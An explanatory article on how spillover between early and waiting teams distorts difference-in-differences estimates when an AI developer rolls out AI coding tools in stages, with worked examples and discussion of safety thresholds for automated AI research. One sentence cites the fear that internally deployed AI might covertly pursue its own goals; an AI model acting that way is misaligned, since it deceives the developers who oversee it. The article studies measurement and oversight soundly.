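# Spillover between early and waiting teams when an AI developer rolls out AI tools in stages

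## Staged tool rollouts inside an AI developer and what they are meant to measure

A staged rollout gives a new tool to different groups in an organisation at different dates. Companies that train large AI models often introduce new AI tools to their own researchers this way. While some teams have the tool (the early teams) and others do not yet (the waiting teams), the difference in how much they get done can be used to estimate how much the tool speeds up research. But because teams inside one company share a great deal, one team's access can change what another team gets done. Statisticians call this interference, and the resulting gain or loss is a spillover. Depending on its direction, spillover can make the estimate too low or too high.

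An imaginary lab has 1,000 researchers in 40 teams of 25, and a new coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and corrects software with little supervision. Twenty teams get the agent in March and the other twenty get it in June. Management counts the experiments each team completes in a month, a crude measure but good enough for this example. In February the early teams average 100 and the waiting teams 90. In May the early teams average 130 and the waiting teams 99.

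How much the agent added depends on how many experiments the early teams would have completed in May without it. Nobody can observe this counterfactual number, because the same teams cannot spend May both with and without the agent, so the lab needs a stand-in for it.

Difference-in-differences estimates the agent's effect by subtracting the waiting teams' change in output from the early teams' change over the same months. From February to May, the early teams rose from 100 to 130 experiments per team per month, but that rise includes the effects of everything else that changed, such as new hires or faster chips. Subtracting the waiting teams' rise of 9 over the same period leaves 21. Comparing only the May figures, 130 and 99, would overstate the effect because the early teams were already 10 ahead before anyone used the agent. The method assumes that without the agent both groups would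 have changed by the same amount, which economists call the parallel-trends assumption. If so, the early teams would have reached 109 anyway, and the agent raised their output by about 19%.

The early teams are the treatment group and the waiting teams are the control group. Parallel trends are easiest to believe if the lab picks the early teams at random, because then no trait can systematically favour one group, whether it is skill, workload, enthusiasm or something nobody thought to record. Chance can still produce a gap, but statisticians can calculate how large a gap to expect. If monthly output varies between teams with a standard deviation of 20 experiments, the difference between two random groups of 20 teams has a standard error of about 6 (20 × √(1/20 + 1/20)), even if the agent has no effect. The lab could therefore distinguish an effect of 21 experiments a month from chance, but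 not an effect of 5.

Real rollouts often have more than two start dates. The lab might give the tool to ten teams a month for four months, using each group as a comparison until its turn comes. Statisticians call this staggered adoption. The comparison ends when the last group gets the tool, because no waiting teams are left.

This arithmetic assumes that the waiting teams' output in May is what it would have been if no team had the agent. It relies on the no-interference assumption, which says that a team's output depends on whether that team has the tool but not on which other teams have it. (This is one half of the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA. The other half is that "having the tool" means the same thing for every team.) If the no-interference assumption holds, each team has only two possible results for May, one with the agent and one without. If it fails, a team's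 result can depend on which of the 40 teams have the agent, and there are 2⁴⁰ possible combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. A team's output without the agent is then no longer a single number. The waiting teams' 99 is their output while twenty other teams have the agent, but the lab wanted to know what their output would be if no team had it.

The assumption also lets the lab scale up its result. If the early teams are typical and no team affects another, giving the agent to all 40 teams adds 40 × 21 = 840 experiments a month. This difference between everyone having the tool and nobody having it is the full-rollout effect, which is usually what a developer wants to know. With interference, multiplying the gain per team by 40 no longer gives the full-rollout effect.

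### The thresholds that such an estimate would inform

A developer has both commercial and safety reasons to want the number. Several AI companies have published safety frameworks that tie precautions to what their models can do and treat AI that accelerates AI research as a hazard in its own right. The reason given in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is that faster AI research could bring on all the other dangers the company tracks, such as help with biological weapons, in very quick succession.

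Under version 3.4 of that policy, in force since 8 July 2026, there are two ways to meet the threshold for automated research. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has several parts:

- Anthropic observes or expects aggregate AI capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate. The baseline is both the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations.
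- It is plausible that the doubling is substantially due to the automation of research or engineering, and not to more staff, more computing power or general productivity.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

Doubling the pace of progress here means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, the computing power used for training triples in a baseline year and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. These gains multiply, so a doubled pace would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a single year.

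Anthropic took several attempts to arrive at this wording. Until February 2026 it had two thresholds for AI research. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the lower one as a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and the higher one as a dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling. Version 3.0 replaced both with a single threshold, a model able to compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the progress of AI or doubling the productivity of researchers. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant aggregate progress. The two can differ a good deal, since doubling the input to research need not double its output.

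Under the July revision, steady or slowing AI progress does not meet the threshold, even if Anthropic estimates that progress would be far slower without AI tools. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to detect the start of a runaway process, and a steady trend might just continue. Even a flawless comparison of early and waiting teams therefore could not show that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, because it estimates only this kind of difference with and without AI tools, and does so for team output, not AI progress. The comparison would be relevant mainly to the condition about causes, since it would help separate the contribution of AI tools from that of extra staff and chips.

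OpenAI's thresholds are closer to what a rollout measures. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the "High" level for AI self-improvement is an impact equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024. One way to reach the "Critical" level is to produce a generational improvement in models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind refers to AI progress substantially faster than historical rates, without giving a multiple, and separately to the full automation of any team at Google that works on improving AI.

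In August 2026, Anthropic judged that it had not met its threshold, but was less confident of this than before, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit evaluator that had seen a private version of Anthropic's analysis, thought it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that by METR's calculation the private figures implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by that date. On 10 November, Anthropic declared in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress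 and on what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

The evidence behind these judgements is imprecise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are improving at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3, and that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. The interval includes both a modest speed-up and one well past the threshold. Outsiders cannot easily narrow it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

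Another difficulty, which Zinner points out, is that by the time a benchmark trend shows faster progress, the research that produced the models is already over. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that it had in the past recognised an acceleration only after it had happened. Comparisons between teams could give a result within weeks of a tool's arrival and provide evidence about causes, which is the best argument for trying to get them right.

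### Who gets a new model first

Developers already stage access to new models, for reasons unrelated to measurement. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before releasing them publicly; Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Access can also widen in steps within the company. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked AI companies in a survey whether outside safety tests came before or after "broad internal deployment", which allows for a narrower stage beforehand.

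Anthropic went through such a stage with a model it calls Model 2. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company does not plan to release it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the review that comes before internal deployment. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the review for Model 2 included a limited deployment in places with better controls, as a precaution. The limited stage did not last long. By mid-August, SiliconANGLE reported, Anthropic's staff were using the model heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work.

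*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal deployment, describes the fear behind this kind of caution, which is that a developer might unknowingly hand its research to a system that covertly pursues its own goals. It therefore makes sense to start where staff can watch the model most closely. For a while, some parts of the company have the model and others do not, and an analyst could compare them to estimate how much the model speeds up research.

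But that order of access is far from random. The example lab might first give its agent to teams that already work in closely logged, isolated environments. Those teams may do well-specified engineering, where a coding agent helps most, or they may have extra review steps that reduce the gain. Other ways of choosing the early teams have the same problem. Keen volunteers are likely to get more out of a tool than reluctant colleagues, and managers may favour a team that is about to start a period of intense work.

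Difference-in-differences removes some of this. If the early teams are more productive by the same amount every month, the subtraction cancels their lead. It doesn't cancel a difference in how fast the two groups would have improved without the agent. Suppose the agent has no effect, but the early teams had just finished setting up new projects and would have gained 15 experiments by May anyway, while the waiting teams would have gained 9. The calculation would then give an effect of 6 experiments. Even a correct estimate for closely controlled teams might not apply to the lab's other teams.

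This is a selection problem, which is easy to confuse with spillover because both distort the comparison between early and waiting teams. Choosing the early teams at random would remove the selection problem but not the spillover, since the waiting teams would still use code that the early teams wrote with the agent. Isolating the waiting teams completely would prevent spillover, but they would still be a different kind of team. Collecting more data of the same kind would fix neither problem. The two can also occur together. A team that works behind strict access controls may be unusual and may also share less of its work with other teams, so a rollout that starts there could show less spillover than the wider one that follows.

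In the example lab, the waiting teams' nine extra experiments include any spillover from the early teams, but the calculation treats all nine as ordinary growth. Some of the nine may have come through shared code, as when an early team uses the agent to rewrite the library that loads training data and everybody's jobs run faster. Some may have come through people, as when a researcher on a waiting team asks a friend on an early team to try the agent on a stubborn bug, or picks up a better way of organising experiments in conversation. Shared computing capacity has the opposite effect, because early teams that write experiments faster also submit more of them to the same chips. The queue grows, and the waiting teams finish fewer experiments than they would have in a lab without the agent. Help that arrives through code and people makes the agent look weaker than it is, while longer queues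 make it look stronger. The nine could be the sum of a large gain and a large loss, which the monthly totals would not show.

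## How spillover distorts the comparison between early and waiting teams

How far off the estimate is depends on how a team's output responds when other teams get the tool. Let Y(d, p) be a team's monthly output, where d is 1 if the team itself has the tool and 0 if it does not, and p is the share of the other teams that have it. In May, half the teams in the example lab have the agent, so an early team completes Y(1, 0.5) experiments and a waiting team completes Y(0, 0.5). (Strictly, the share is 19 out of 39 for an early team and 20 out of 39 for a waiting team, but the gap is too small to matter.)

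With interference, "the effect of the tool" can mean several things:

- The direct effect is Y(1, p) − Y(0, p), the change in a team's output from its own access while other teams' access stays fixed.
- The spillover on waiting teams is Y(0, p) − Y(0, 0), which is what a team without the tool gains or loses because other teams have it.
- The full-rollout effect is Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0).

If the lab picks the early teams at random, their output minus the waiting teams' output equals Y(1, p) − Y(0, p), apart from chance differences. This is the direct effect at the current share p. It leaves out what the waiting teams have already gained or lost from the early teams' access, and what the early teams will gain or lose once the waiting teams get the tool.

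### A numerical model

The simplest model with spillover is Y = 100 + a·d + b·p, where Y is the number of experiments a team completes in a month, d is 1 if the team has the tool and 0 if it doesn't, and p is the share of other teams that have it. A team completes 100 experiments a month when nobody has the tool, and gains a from its own access. The spillover effect, b, is the change in its output when the share of other teams with the tool goes from none to all. Better shared code would make b positive, and longer queues for chips would make it negative. Suppose that a is 20 and half the teams have the tool.

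| | b = 10 | b = −15 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody has the tool, Y(0, 0) | 100 | 100 |
| Waiting team, Y(0, 0.5) | 105 | 92.5 |
| Early team, Y(1, 0.5) | 125 | 112.5 |
| Everybody has the tool, Y(1, 1) | 130 | 105 |
| Early team minus waiting team | 20 | 20 |
| Full-rollout effect | 30 | 5 |

The comparison gives 20 in both cases, but the full rollout adds 30 experiments per team in one and 5 in the other. The error is exactly b because the spillover changes early and waiting teams' output by the same amount, so subtracting one from the other removes it. Data from more teams or months would make the estimate of 20 more precise but no closer to 30 or 5.

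The error can even reverse the conclusion. If b were −25, the comparison would still give 20, although each team would complete 5 fewer experiments after the full rollout. If b were −50, the early teams would complete 95 and the waiting teams 75. Both would already be doing worse than before the tool arrived, yet the comparison would still show a gain of 20. According to *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini, 2026), Michael Sobel showed in 2006 that researchers who ignore spillover can judge a programme beneficial when it harms both the people in it and those around them.

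A randomised comparison can still show that the tool does something. *Reasoning about Interference Between Units* (Bowers and Fredrickson, 2011) explains that an experimenter needs no assumptions about interference to test the hypothesis that the treatment affects nobody. If the hypothesis is true, every outcome would have been the same whoever got the treatment, so the experimenter can calculate how large a gap chance alone would produce. The example lab's gap of 21 would be enough to reject the hypothesis. The absence of a gap proves much less. In an experiment the paper describes, people who receive some information forward it to friends in the control group, so everyone might change their behaviour while the two groups' averages still match.

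### When the tool's value depends on how many teams have it

In this model, a team gains 20 from its own access regardless of how many other teams have the tool. In practice, the tool might be worth more when colleagues use it too, or less when a team already benefits from its neighbours' access. An interaction term allows for both: Y = 100 + a·d + b·p + c·d·p. The direct effect is now a + c·p, and the full-rollout effect is a + b + c. Comparing early and waiting teams measures only the direct effect, so it leaves out b + c·(1 − p).

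Suppose that a is 20, b is 10 and c is −16. The comparison gives an effect of 16 experiments a month when a quarter of the teams have the tool, 12 when half have it and 8 when three quarters have it. An analyst might conclude from this decline that the novelty was wearing off, although the tool had not changed and the full-rollout effect is 14 throughout. Once every team has the tool, a single team that gave it up would lose only 4 experiments a month, but if every team gave it up, each would lose 14.

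Repeating the comparison at different stages can therefore give some evidence about c, if the tool and people's skill with it don't change in the meantime. It gives no evidence about b, because b cancels out at every stage.

### How statisticians define interference

The formal definitions of interference began as assumptions that it does not occur. Celli and colleagues credit David Cox with first formalising the no-interference assumption, in 1958. According to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), Donald Rubin made it one of the two parts of the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA) in 1980. *Regression and Causality* (2020) quotes Rubin's 1986 wording, which also requires a unit's outcome with a given treatment to be the same however the experimenter assigns treatments.

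Manski (2013), in *Identification of treatment response with social interactions*, defines a person's response as a function of the treatments that everyone in the population receives. The traditional assumption, which Manski calls individualistic treatment response, is one extreme, where only a person's own treatment matters. The other extreme is unrestricted interaction. Two intermediate cases are interactions within reference groups, where a person's response depends only on the treatments of people in their group, and anonymous interactions, where it matters how many others get the treatment but not who they are. Y(d, p) assumes anonymous interactions across the whole lab, so a team's outcome depends only on its own status d and the share p, instead of on all 2⁴⁰ possible combinations of access.

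In 2008, Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran defined treatment effects for populations that divide into separate groups, with interference inside each group but none between groups. Celli and colleagues list these as direct, indirect, total and overall effects. The indirect effect corresponds to the spillover on waiting teams. The framework needs several groups, some with more treatment than others, so it does not fit a lab where everybody waits for the same chips, which is a single group.

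Teams in a real lab also do not affect one another equally. Two teams that train the same model share far more than either does with a team building evaluation software. To allow for this, the analyst can replace p with each team's own exposure, such as the share of its linked teams that have the tool. Butts (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers*, considers other measures: whether any treated unit is nearby, how many are, and a sum in which closer units count for more. Each measure assumes something different about how spillover spreads. A yes-or-no measure, for instance, assumes that a second neighbour with the tool has no additional effect.

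### Difference-in-differences with unequal exposure

Difference-in-differences compares changes in output, so let g be the growth that both groups would have had without the tool. Before the rollout, every team's exposure is zero. By the time of the comparison, output has changed by:

- g + a + b × (rise in early teams' exposure) for the early teams
- g + b × (rise in waiting teams' exposure) for the waiting teams

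Subtracting the waiting teams' change from the early teams' gives the estimate:

a + b × (rise in early teams' exposure − rise in waiting teams' exposure)

Spillover affects the estimate only through the gap in exposure between the two groups. If exposure rises equally in both, the spillover cancels out of the estimate, however large it is. The gap depends on who works with whom. The following table again uses a = 20.

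| Final exposure of early and waiting teams | Estimate if b = 10 | Estimate if b = −15 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 and 0.5 (links spread evenly) | 20 | 20 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 (early teams mostly linked to each other) | 24 | 14 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 (early teams mostly linked to waiting teams) | 16 | 26 |
| 1 and 0 (no links between the groups) | 30 | 5 |
| Full-rollout effect | 30 | 5 |

If no early team is linked to a waiting team, the estimate equals the full-rollout effect, because all of an early team's neighbours have the tool and none of a waiting team's do. Researchers can try to get close to this separation by randomising whole clusters of teams.

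Estimates are worst when early teams are linked mostly to waiting teams. A careful lab could easily cause this by accident if it tried to make the groups comparable by pairing similar teams and tossing a coin to decide which of each pair goes first. Similar teams often share the most code and talk to each other most, so this would leave every early team closely linked to a waiting one.

Economists have run into the same problem with neighbouring districts, which are close enough to be similar but may also be affected by the policy being studied. Butts discusses two studies of Empowerment Zones, areas in which the US government gave firms tax incentives to reduce unemployment and poverty. One study compared the zones with neighbourhoods less than 1,000 feet outside them and found almost no effect on poverty. The other compared them with areas that had applied unsuccessfully, most of them far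 away, and found large reductions. Butts suggests that the zones may also have helped the neighbourhoods just outside, which would hide the effect in the close comparison. That would reconcile the results, though the distant areas may also differ from the zones in other ways.

In the example lab, the estimate was 21 and the waiting teams' output rose by 9. Suppose exposure is one half in both groups. If b is 10, 5 of those 9 experiments are spillover, and the full-rollout effect is 31 per team, or 1,240 experiments a month across the 40 teams. If b is −15, the waiting teams lost 7.5 experiments because of the early teams' use of the agent and would otherwise have gained 16.5. The full-rollout effect is then only 6 per team, or 240 across the lab. The monthly totals are equally consistent with either value of b, and also with no spillover, which would make the lab-wide effect 840.

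### Two sources of bias

Butts proves a general version of this result that does not depend on a linear model. Spillover enters difference-in-differences in two places. It changes the outcomes of the comparison units, which then no longer show what would have happened without the treatment. It also changes the outcomes of treated units that have other treated units nearby, so their gains are not due to their own treatment alone. If the two groups would have followed parallel trends with no treatment anywhere, then:

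difference-in-differences = effect of own treatment at zero exposure + average spillover on treated units − average spillover on comparison units

(Butts uses "direct effect" only for the effect at zero exposure, and calls the effect of a unit's own treatment at a given level of exposure the "switching effect".)

Whether both sources count as errors depends on which effect is being estimated. Butts calls the effect of a unit's own treatment plus the spillover on treated units the total effect, which for the early teams is Y(1, p) − Y(0, 0). If the goal is to estimate the total effect, only the spillover on comparison units is an error. The method subtracts that spillover, so the estimate is too low when the spillover is positive and too high when it is negative.

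Butts shows how much this can matter using the Tennessee Valley Authority, a New Deal programme of dams and cheap electricity. Patrick Kline and Enrico Moretti had compared counties inside the Authority's area with counties outside it. In a standard difference-in-differences of this kind, the programme appears to have lowered agricultural employment by 5.1% per decade and raised manufacturing employment by 5.6% between 1940 and 2000. Butts then estimated separate spillovers for counties up to 200 miles away and found that they were negative for both kinds of employment. For example, farm employment within 50 miles of the border fell by 3.7% per decade, probably because factory jobs inside the area drew workers away.

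After Butts accounted for spillovers, the estimated decline in farming grew to 7.4% per decade, while the estimated gain in manufacturing shrank to 3.5% and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The negative spillovers had hidden part of the loss in farming and inflated the gain in manufacturing. Over the shorter period from 1940 to 1960, Butts found no clear spillovers in either sector. A lab that wants an answer within weeks can miss spillovers that take longer to build up.

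The correction works only if some counties are far enough away that the programme doesn't affect them. Butts notes that this fails when a policy shifts the whole economy. A single company may have no team that is unaffected by the others.

### What remains when nobody knows the pattern of spillover

Mealli and Viviens (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference*, assume nothing about who affects whom. They make only the usual assumptions that nobody reacts to the treatment in advance and that both groups would have followed parallel trends if nobody had received it. They prove that difference-in-differences then identifies the total effect on treated units minus the spillover on comparison units, but cannot separate the two. An estimate of zero could mean that the treatment did nothing, helped both groups equally or harmed both equally. A positive estimate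 means only that the treatment affected the treated group more favorably than the comparison group.

Mealli and Viviens use David Card and Alan Krueger's minimum wage study as their example. In 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while neighbouring Pennsylvania did not change its own. Card and Krueger surveyed fast-food restaurants in both states before and after the increase. Average employment per restaurant rose from 20.44 to 21.03 full-time equivalents in New Jersey and fell from 23.33 to 21.17 in Pennsylvania, which gives an estimated effect of 2.75 extra workers per restaurant. Most of that comes from the fall in Pennsylvania, which may be a spillover if some Pennsylvanians crossed the border for the higher wage. Mealli and Viviens point out that the wage increase could even have reduced employment in both states, provided the reduction was larger in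 Pennsylvania.

Assuming the direction of the spillover can recover some of the lost information. If the spillover on comparison units is positive, the estimate is a lower bound on the total effect on treated units, and if it is negative, the estimate is an upper bound. Mealli and Viviens consider this assumption reasonable when researchers understand how the spillover works, as with herd immunity in a drug trial, but unrealistic when the spillover comes from adjustments across a whole market. A lab has both kinds of spillover. Better shared code helps the waiting teams, but competition for chips works much like a market, so the bound is useful only if the lab knows which effect is stronger.

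Alternatively, one can assume that the treatment affects treated units at least as strongly as it affects comparison units. The estimate then has the same sign as the total effect on treated units. But that is the effect of the rollout so far, which Mealli and Viviens note is different from the effect of treating everyone rather than no one. Suppose that a quarter of the teams have the tool, a is 20 and b is −30. An early team completes 112.5 experiments, 12.5 more than if no team had the tool, and a waiting team completes 92.5, which is 7.5 fewer. The assumption holds, and the estimate has the right sign for the early teams. But if every team had the tool, each would complete 90 experiments, 10 fewer than if none had it.

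Mealli and Viviens also suggest asking how large the spillover would have to be to overturn a result. In the example lab, the agent's total effect on the early teams would be zero only if its use had reduced the waiting teams' output by 21 experiments each. That would mean the waiting teams would have grown from 90 to 120 in three months without the agent, which is hard to believe. A smaller loss would bring the full-rollout effect to zero. If exposure is one half for both groups and the model is linear, a loss of 10.5 would be enough, and the waiting teams would have grown to 109.5 without the agent. Judging whether that is plausible requires a forecast of what the lab would have produced without the agent. Celli and colleagues propose using such forecasts in place of a comparison group when spillover reaches everyone, though they trust them mainly over short periods.

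### What changes with each wave

If the lab gives the agent to ten more teams each month, the share with access rises from 25% to 50%, 75% and finally 100%. By the time the third group gets the agent, half the lab has been using it, and the group's earlier output includes any spillover from those 20 teams. The group's output in its last month before access therefore doesn't reliably show what it would produce if no team had the agent.

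*Identification and Estimation of Staggered Difference-in-Differences with Network Spillovers* (Tagawa, 2026) gives a formula for the estimate in a staggered design. The estimate equals the total effect on a group, minus the spillover the group had already received in the baseline month, minus the growth since that month in the spillover on the comparison units. In the linear model with a = 20, b = 10 and equal exposure, once the third group has the agent, each of its teams is 27.5 experiments ahead of where it would be if nobody had ever received it. Spillover already provided 5 of these in the baseline month, the month before the group received the agent. Since then, the spillover on the teams still waiting has grown by 2.5. The estimate is 27.5 − 5 − 2.5 = 20, the same as for the first group.

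Tagawa's total effect also depends on the alternative it is compared with. If the lab had held back only the third group and left the first two with the agent, the third group would be 5 experiments better off than in a lab with no agent, so the total effect would be 22.5. A developer that wants to know how much AI speeds up its research as a whole needs to compare with a lab where nobody has the tool.

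Spillover also undermines the usual check on parallel trends, which tests whether the groups grew at the same rate before treatment. In later waves, the check does not detect spillover that reaches every team equally. Tagawa notes that unequal spillover can make the check fail even when the groups would have followed parallel trends without the treatment. Mealli and Viviens mention a study by Truffa and Wong of how admitting women to universities changed the topics that researchers worked on. Truffa and Wong suspected that universities that admitted women later had already begun to shift under the influence of those that did so earlier.

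*Event-Study Designs for Discrete Outcomes with Latent Transition Heterogeneity* (2026) explains that when waiting teams are the only comparison group, the last period an analyst can evaluate is the one before the final group starts. In the four-wave rollout, that is the third month, when 75% of the teams have the agent. The lab sees Y(0, 0) only before the first wave and Y(1, 1) only after the last, so the full-rollout effect compares two outputs that never occur in the same month. Keeping a few teams without the agent permanently would extend the comparison, but the share with access would then never reach 100%.

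### Early teams as a comparison group

An analyst short of waiting teams may be tempted to use teams that already have the tool as the comparison. A popular regression, which economists call two-way fixed effects, does this automatically. It gives every team its own baseline and every month a change shared by all teams, and estimates a single effect for having the tool. In *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2021) found at least one such regression in 26 of the 100 most cited papers that the *American Economic Review* published from 2015 to 2019.

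The problem is that the regression estimates the common monthly change partly from units that are already treated, as *Regression Not-to-the-Mean* (2026) explains. *Revisiting Event Study Designs* (Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess, 2021) calls comparisons with such units "forbidden" because they are valid only if the treatment effect is the same for every unit and at every time.

De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille's smallest example has two groups and three periods. Suppose that one team gets the tool in month 2 and another in month 3, with no spillover. The tool raises the early team's output by 10 experiments in month 2 and, as its members learn to use it, by 40 in month 3. It raises the late team's output by 10 in month 3. The regression averages two comparisons. From month 1 to month 2, the early team improves by 10 more than the late team, which matches the tool's true effect. From month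 2 to month 3, the late team improves by 10 while the early team, now serving as the control, improves by another 30, which gives −20. The average is −5, although the tool helped both teams in every month they had it.

If the effect fades, the error has the opposite sign. Borusyak and colleagues re-examined how much US households spent out of their tax rebates. Spending jumped when the money arrived and soon fell back, so the conventional regression overstated it. They estimated that households spent 8 to 11% of the rebate in the first quarter, about half the usual estimate. Either error could occur in a coding agent rollout, since a team may get better at using the agent or lose interest.

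The risk grows as the rollout proceeds. *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (2018) shows that the regression is most likely to count an effect negatively in periods when a large share of groups have the treatment, and for groups that have had it for a long time. Butts adds that when such a regression includes spillover, knowing the sign of the spillover is no longer enough to tell whether the estimate is too high or too low. The lab can avoid forbidden comparisons by comparing each new wave only with teams that are still waiting, but spillover can still distort the results, because by the third month those ten waiting teams are working alongside thirty that have the agent.

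## Shared code and infrastructure built with AI

Early teams use the agent to make some changes to code that the waiting teams also use. Software companies usually keep much of their code in a common repository, which holds the current version of every file and a history of the changes. In the example lab, every change to the training code must first pass a suite of automated tests, which takes 30 minutes. A researcher on an early team asks the agent why the tests take so long. The agent finds that the suite rebuilds the same test data hundreds of times. It rewrites the suite to build the data once and submits a pull request, which is a proposal to change the shared code. A colleague reviews the proposal, asks for one correction and merges it into the repository. From then on, the tests take 20 minutes for all 40 teams, including those that have never used the agent.

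If each team runs the tests 300 times a month, it now waits 50 fewer hours. Suppose this lets every team complete 4 more experiments a month, or 160 across the lab. The comparison between early and waiting teams doesn't show this gain, because average output per team rises by 4 in both groups. But if the early team gave up 10 experiments to work on the tests, the average for the twenty early teams falls by half an experiment that month, which lowers the estimated effect of the agent from 21 to 20.5.

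AI developers already get improvements of this kind. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in April 2026 the company's model Claude produced over 800 fixes that reduced one class of API errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. In another case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the debugging flag responsible in about two hours, which would normally have taken an engineer two or three days. Such a repair helps everyone whose jobs were crashing, whether or not they have the tool themselves.

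Smaller favours can also save work for teams still waiting for the tools. O'Reilly recounts that Cat Wu of Anthropic was about to fix a reported problem when she found that a teammate's Claude had already fixed it. The teammate had scheduled Claude to look for unanswered feedback. Wu used Claude too, but the fix would have saved a colleague without it just as much work. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) quote a Microsoft engineer who used an agent to make tools for other teams, and another who finally split a huge test project into five files. When waiting teams share in gains like these, the estimate of the tools' effect is too low.

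By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. A team there that stopped using Claude would still run and edit code that Claude wrote every day.

### The cost of review

Someone has to review the early teams' extra code, and the effect on the estimate depends on which team that person is on. If early teams do all the reviewing, their output already reflects the time it takes. But the people who know a shared library best may be on a waiting team, and review work that falls on waiting teams makes the estimate too high. Suppose that reviewing the early teams' changes reduces each waiting team's output by 5 experiments a month. The early teams then appear 5 experiments further ahead, although no team has completed any more.

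Anthropic reports that human review became a new bottleneck as its engineers produced more code. Its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that code output per engineer grew 200% in a year and that many pull requests get only a skim. Skimming saves reviewers time but lets more defects into code that everyone uses. Trellis (2026), an organisation that examined its own use of AI, found that the total number of pull requests merged each month rose by 55% while human review comments rose by only 19%, so comments per pull request fell by about 23%. Reviewers were evidently not overwhelmed by extra work, but the sample is too small to show whether the code needed fewer comments or got less attention.

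The best-known evidence that the burden falls on experienced people comes from open-source software, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) studied Microsoft-owned projects from July 2020 to July 2022 in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*. In June 2021, GitHub released a preview of its coding assistant Copilot that officially supported only five programming languages. Xu and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare 1,660 projects in those languages with 1,095 in others.

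Pull requests rose by 4.3% in the supported languages, and contributors made 2.4% more revisions to them after submission, holding the number of pull requests constant. Core contributors, the quarter who had been most active before the release, reviewed 6.5% more pull requests and made 19% fewer commits (recorded changes to the code). The least active quarter made 43.5% more commits.

The fall in core contributors' own work is hard to attribute to reviewing alone. According to the paper, each of them reviewed about 10 more pull requests a year and made 164 fewer commits, and ten reviews can hardly take as long as 164 commits. Some of the fall may be regression to the mean, because people who are unusually busy one year tend to be less busy the next, while the least active tend to do more. A separate trend for core contributors in the unsupported languages would remove this effect, but the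 paper's regression equations do not include one. The core contributors may also have been using Copilot, so they cannot be treated as a waiting group.

A second Copilot study, *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* (2024), found a milder burden. Across 7,637 projects, reviews by core developers rose by about 6% in total but by only 1.6% per core developer, because more of them took part.

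A lab might have an easier time than these projects because its contributors are colleagues, not strangers of uneven skill, and its managers can decide who reviews what. But the Copilot of 2021 only suggested code as people typed, and a 4% increase in pull requests is much smaller than the tripling of code output at Anthropic. The open-source studies make it plausible that review moves work from one group to another, but their percentages don't reliably indicate how much work would move in a lab.

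AI can also do some of the reviewing. Anthropic runs an automated reviewer on nearly every pull request, and the share that receive substantive comments has risen from 16% to 54%, though a person still has to approve each one. InfoQ (2026) reports that on changes of more than 1,000 lines, the reviewer raised issues 84% of the time, with an average of 7.5 per change. Anthropic also tested automated review on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its claude.ai service. Automated review may protect waiting teams from defects, but if it also runs on their own pull requests, they are already using part of the new technology, which complicates the comparison with early teams.

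### Building on code that others wrote with AI

After the merge, other people have to understand the code well enough to change it. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) came close to measuring this spillover directly, in a two-phase experiment with 151 participants, almost all professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a small web application for finding recipes, some with AI assistants and some without. In the second, 75 new participants each received one of these solutions at random and added another feature without AI. They were in the position of a waiting team that inherits an early team's code.

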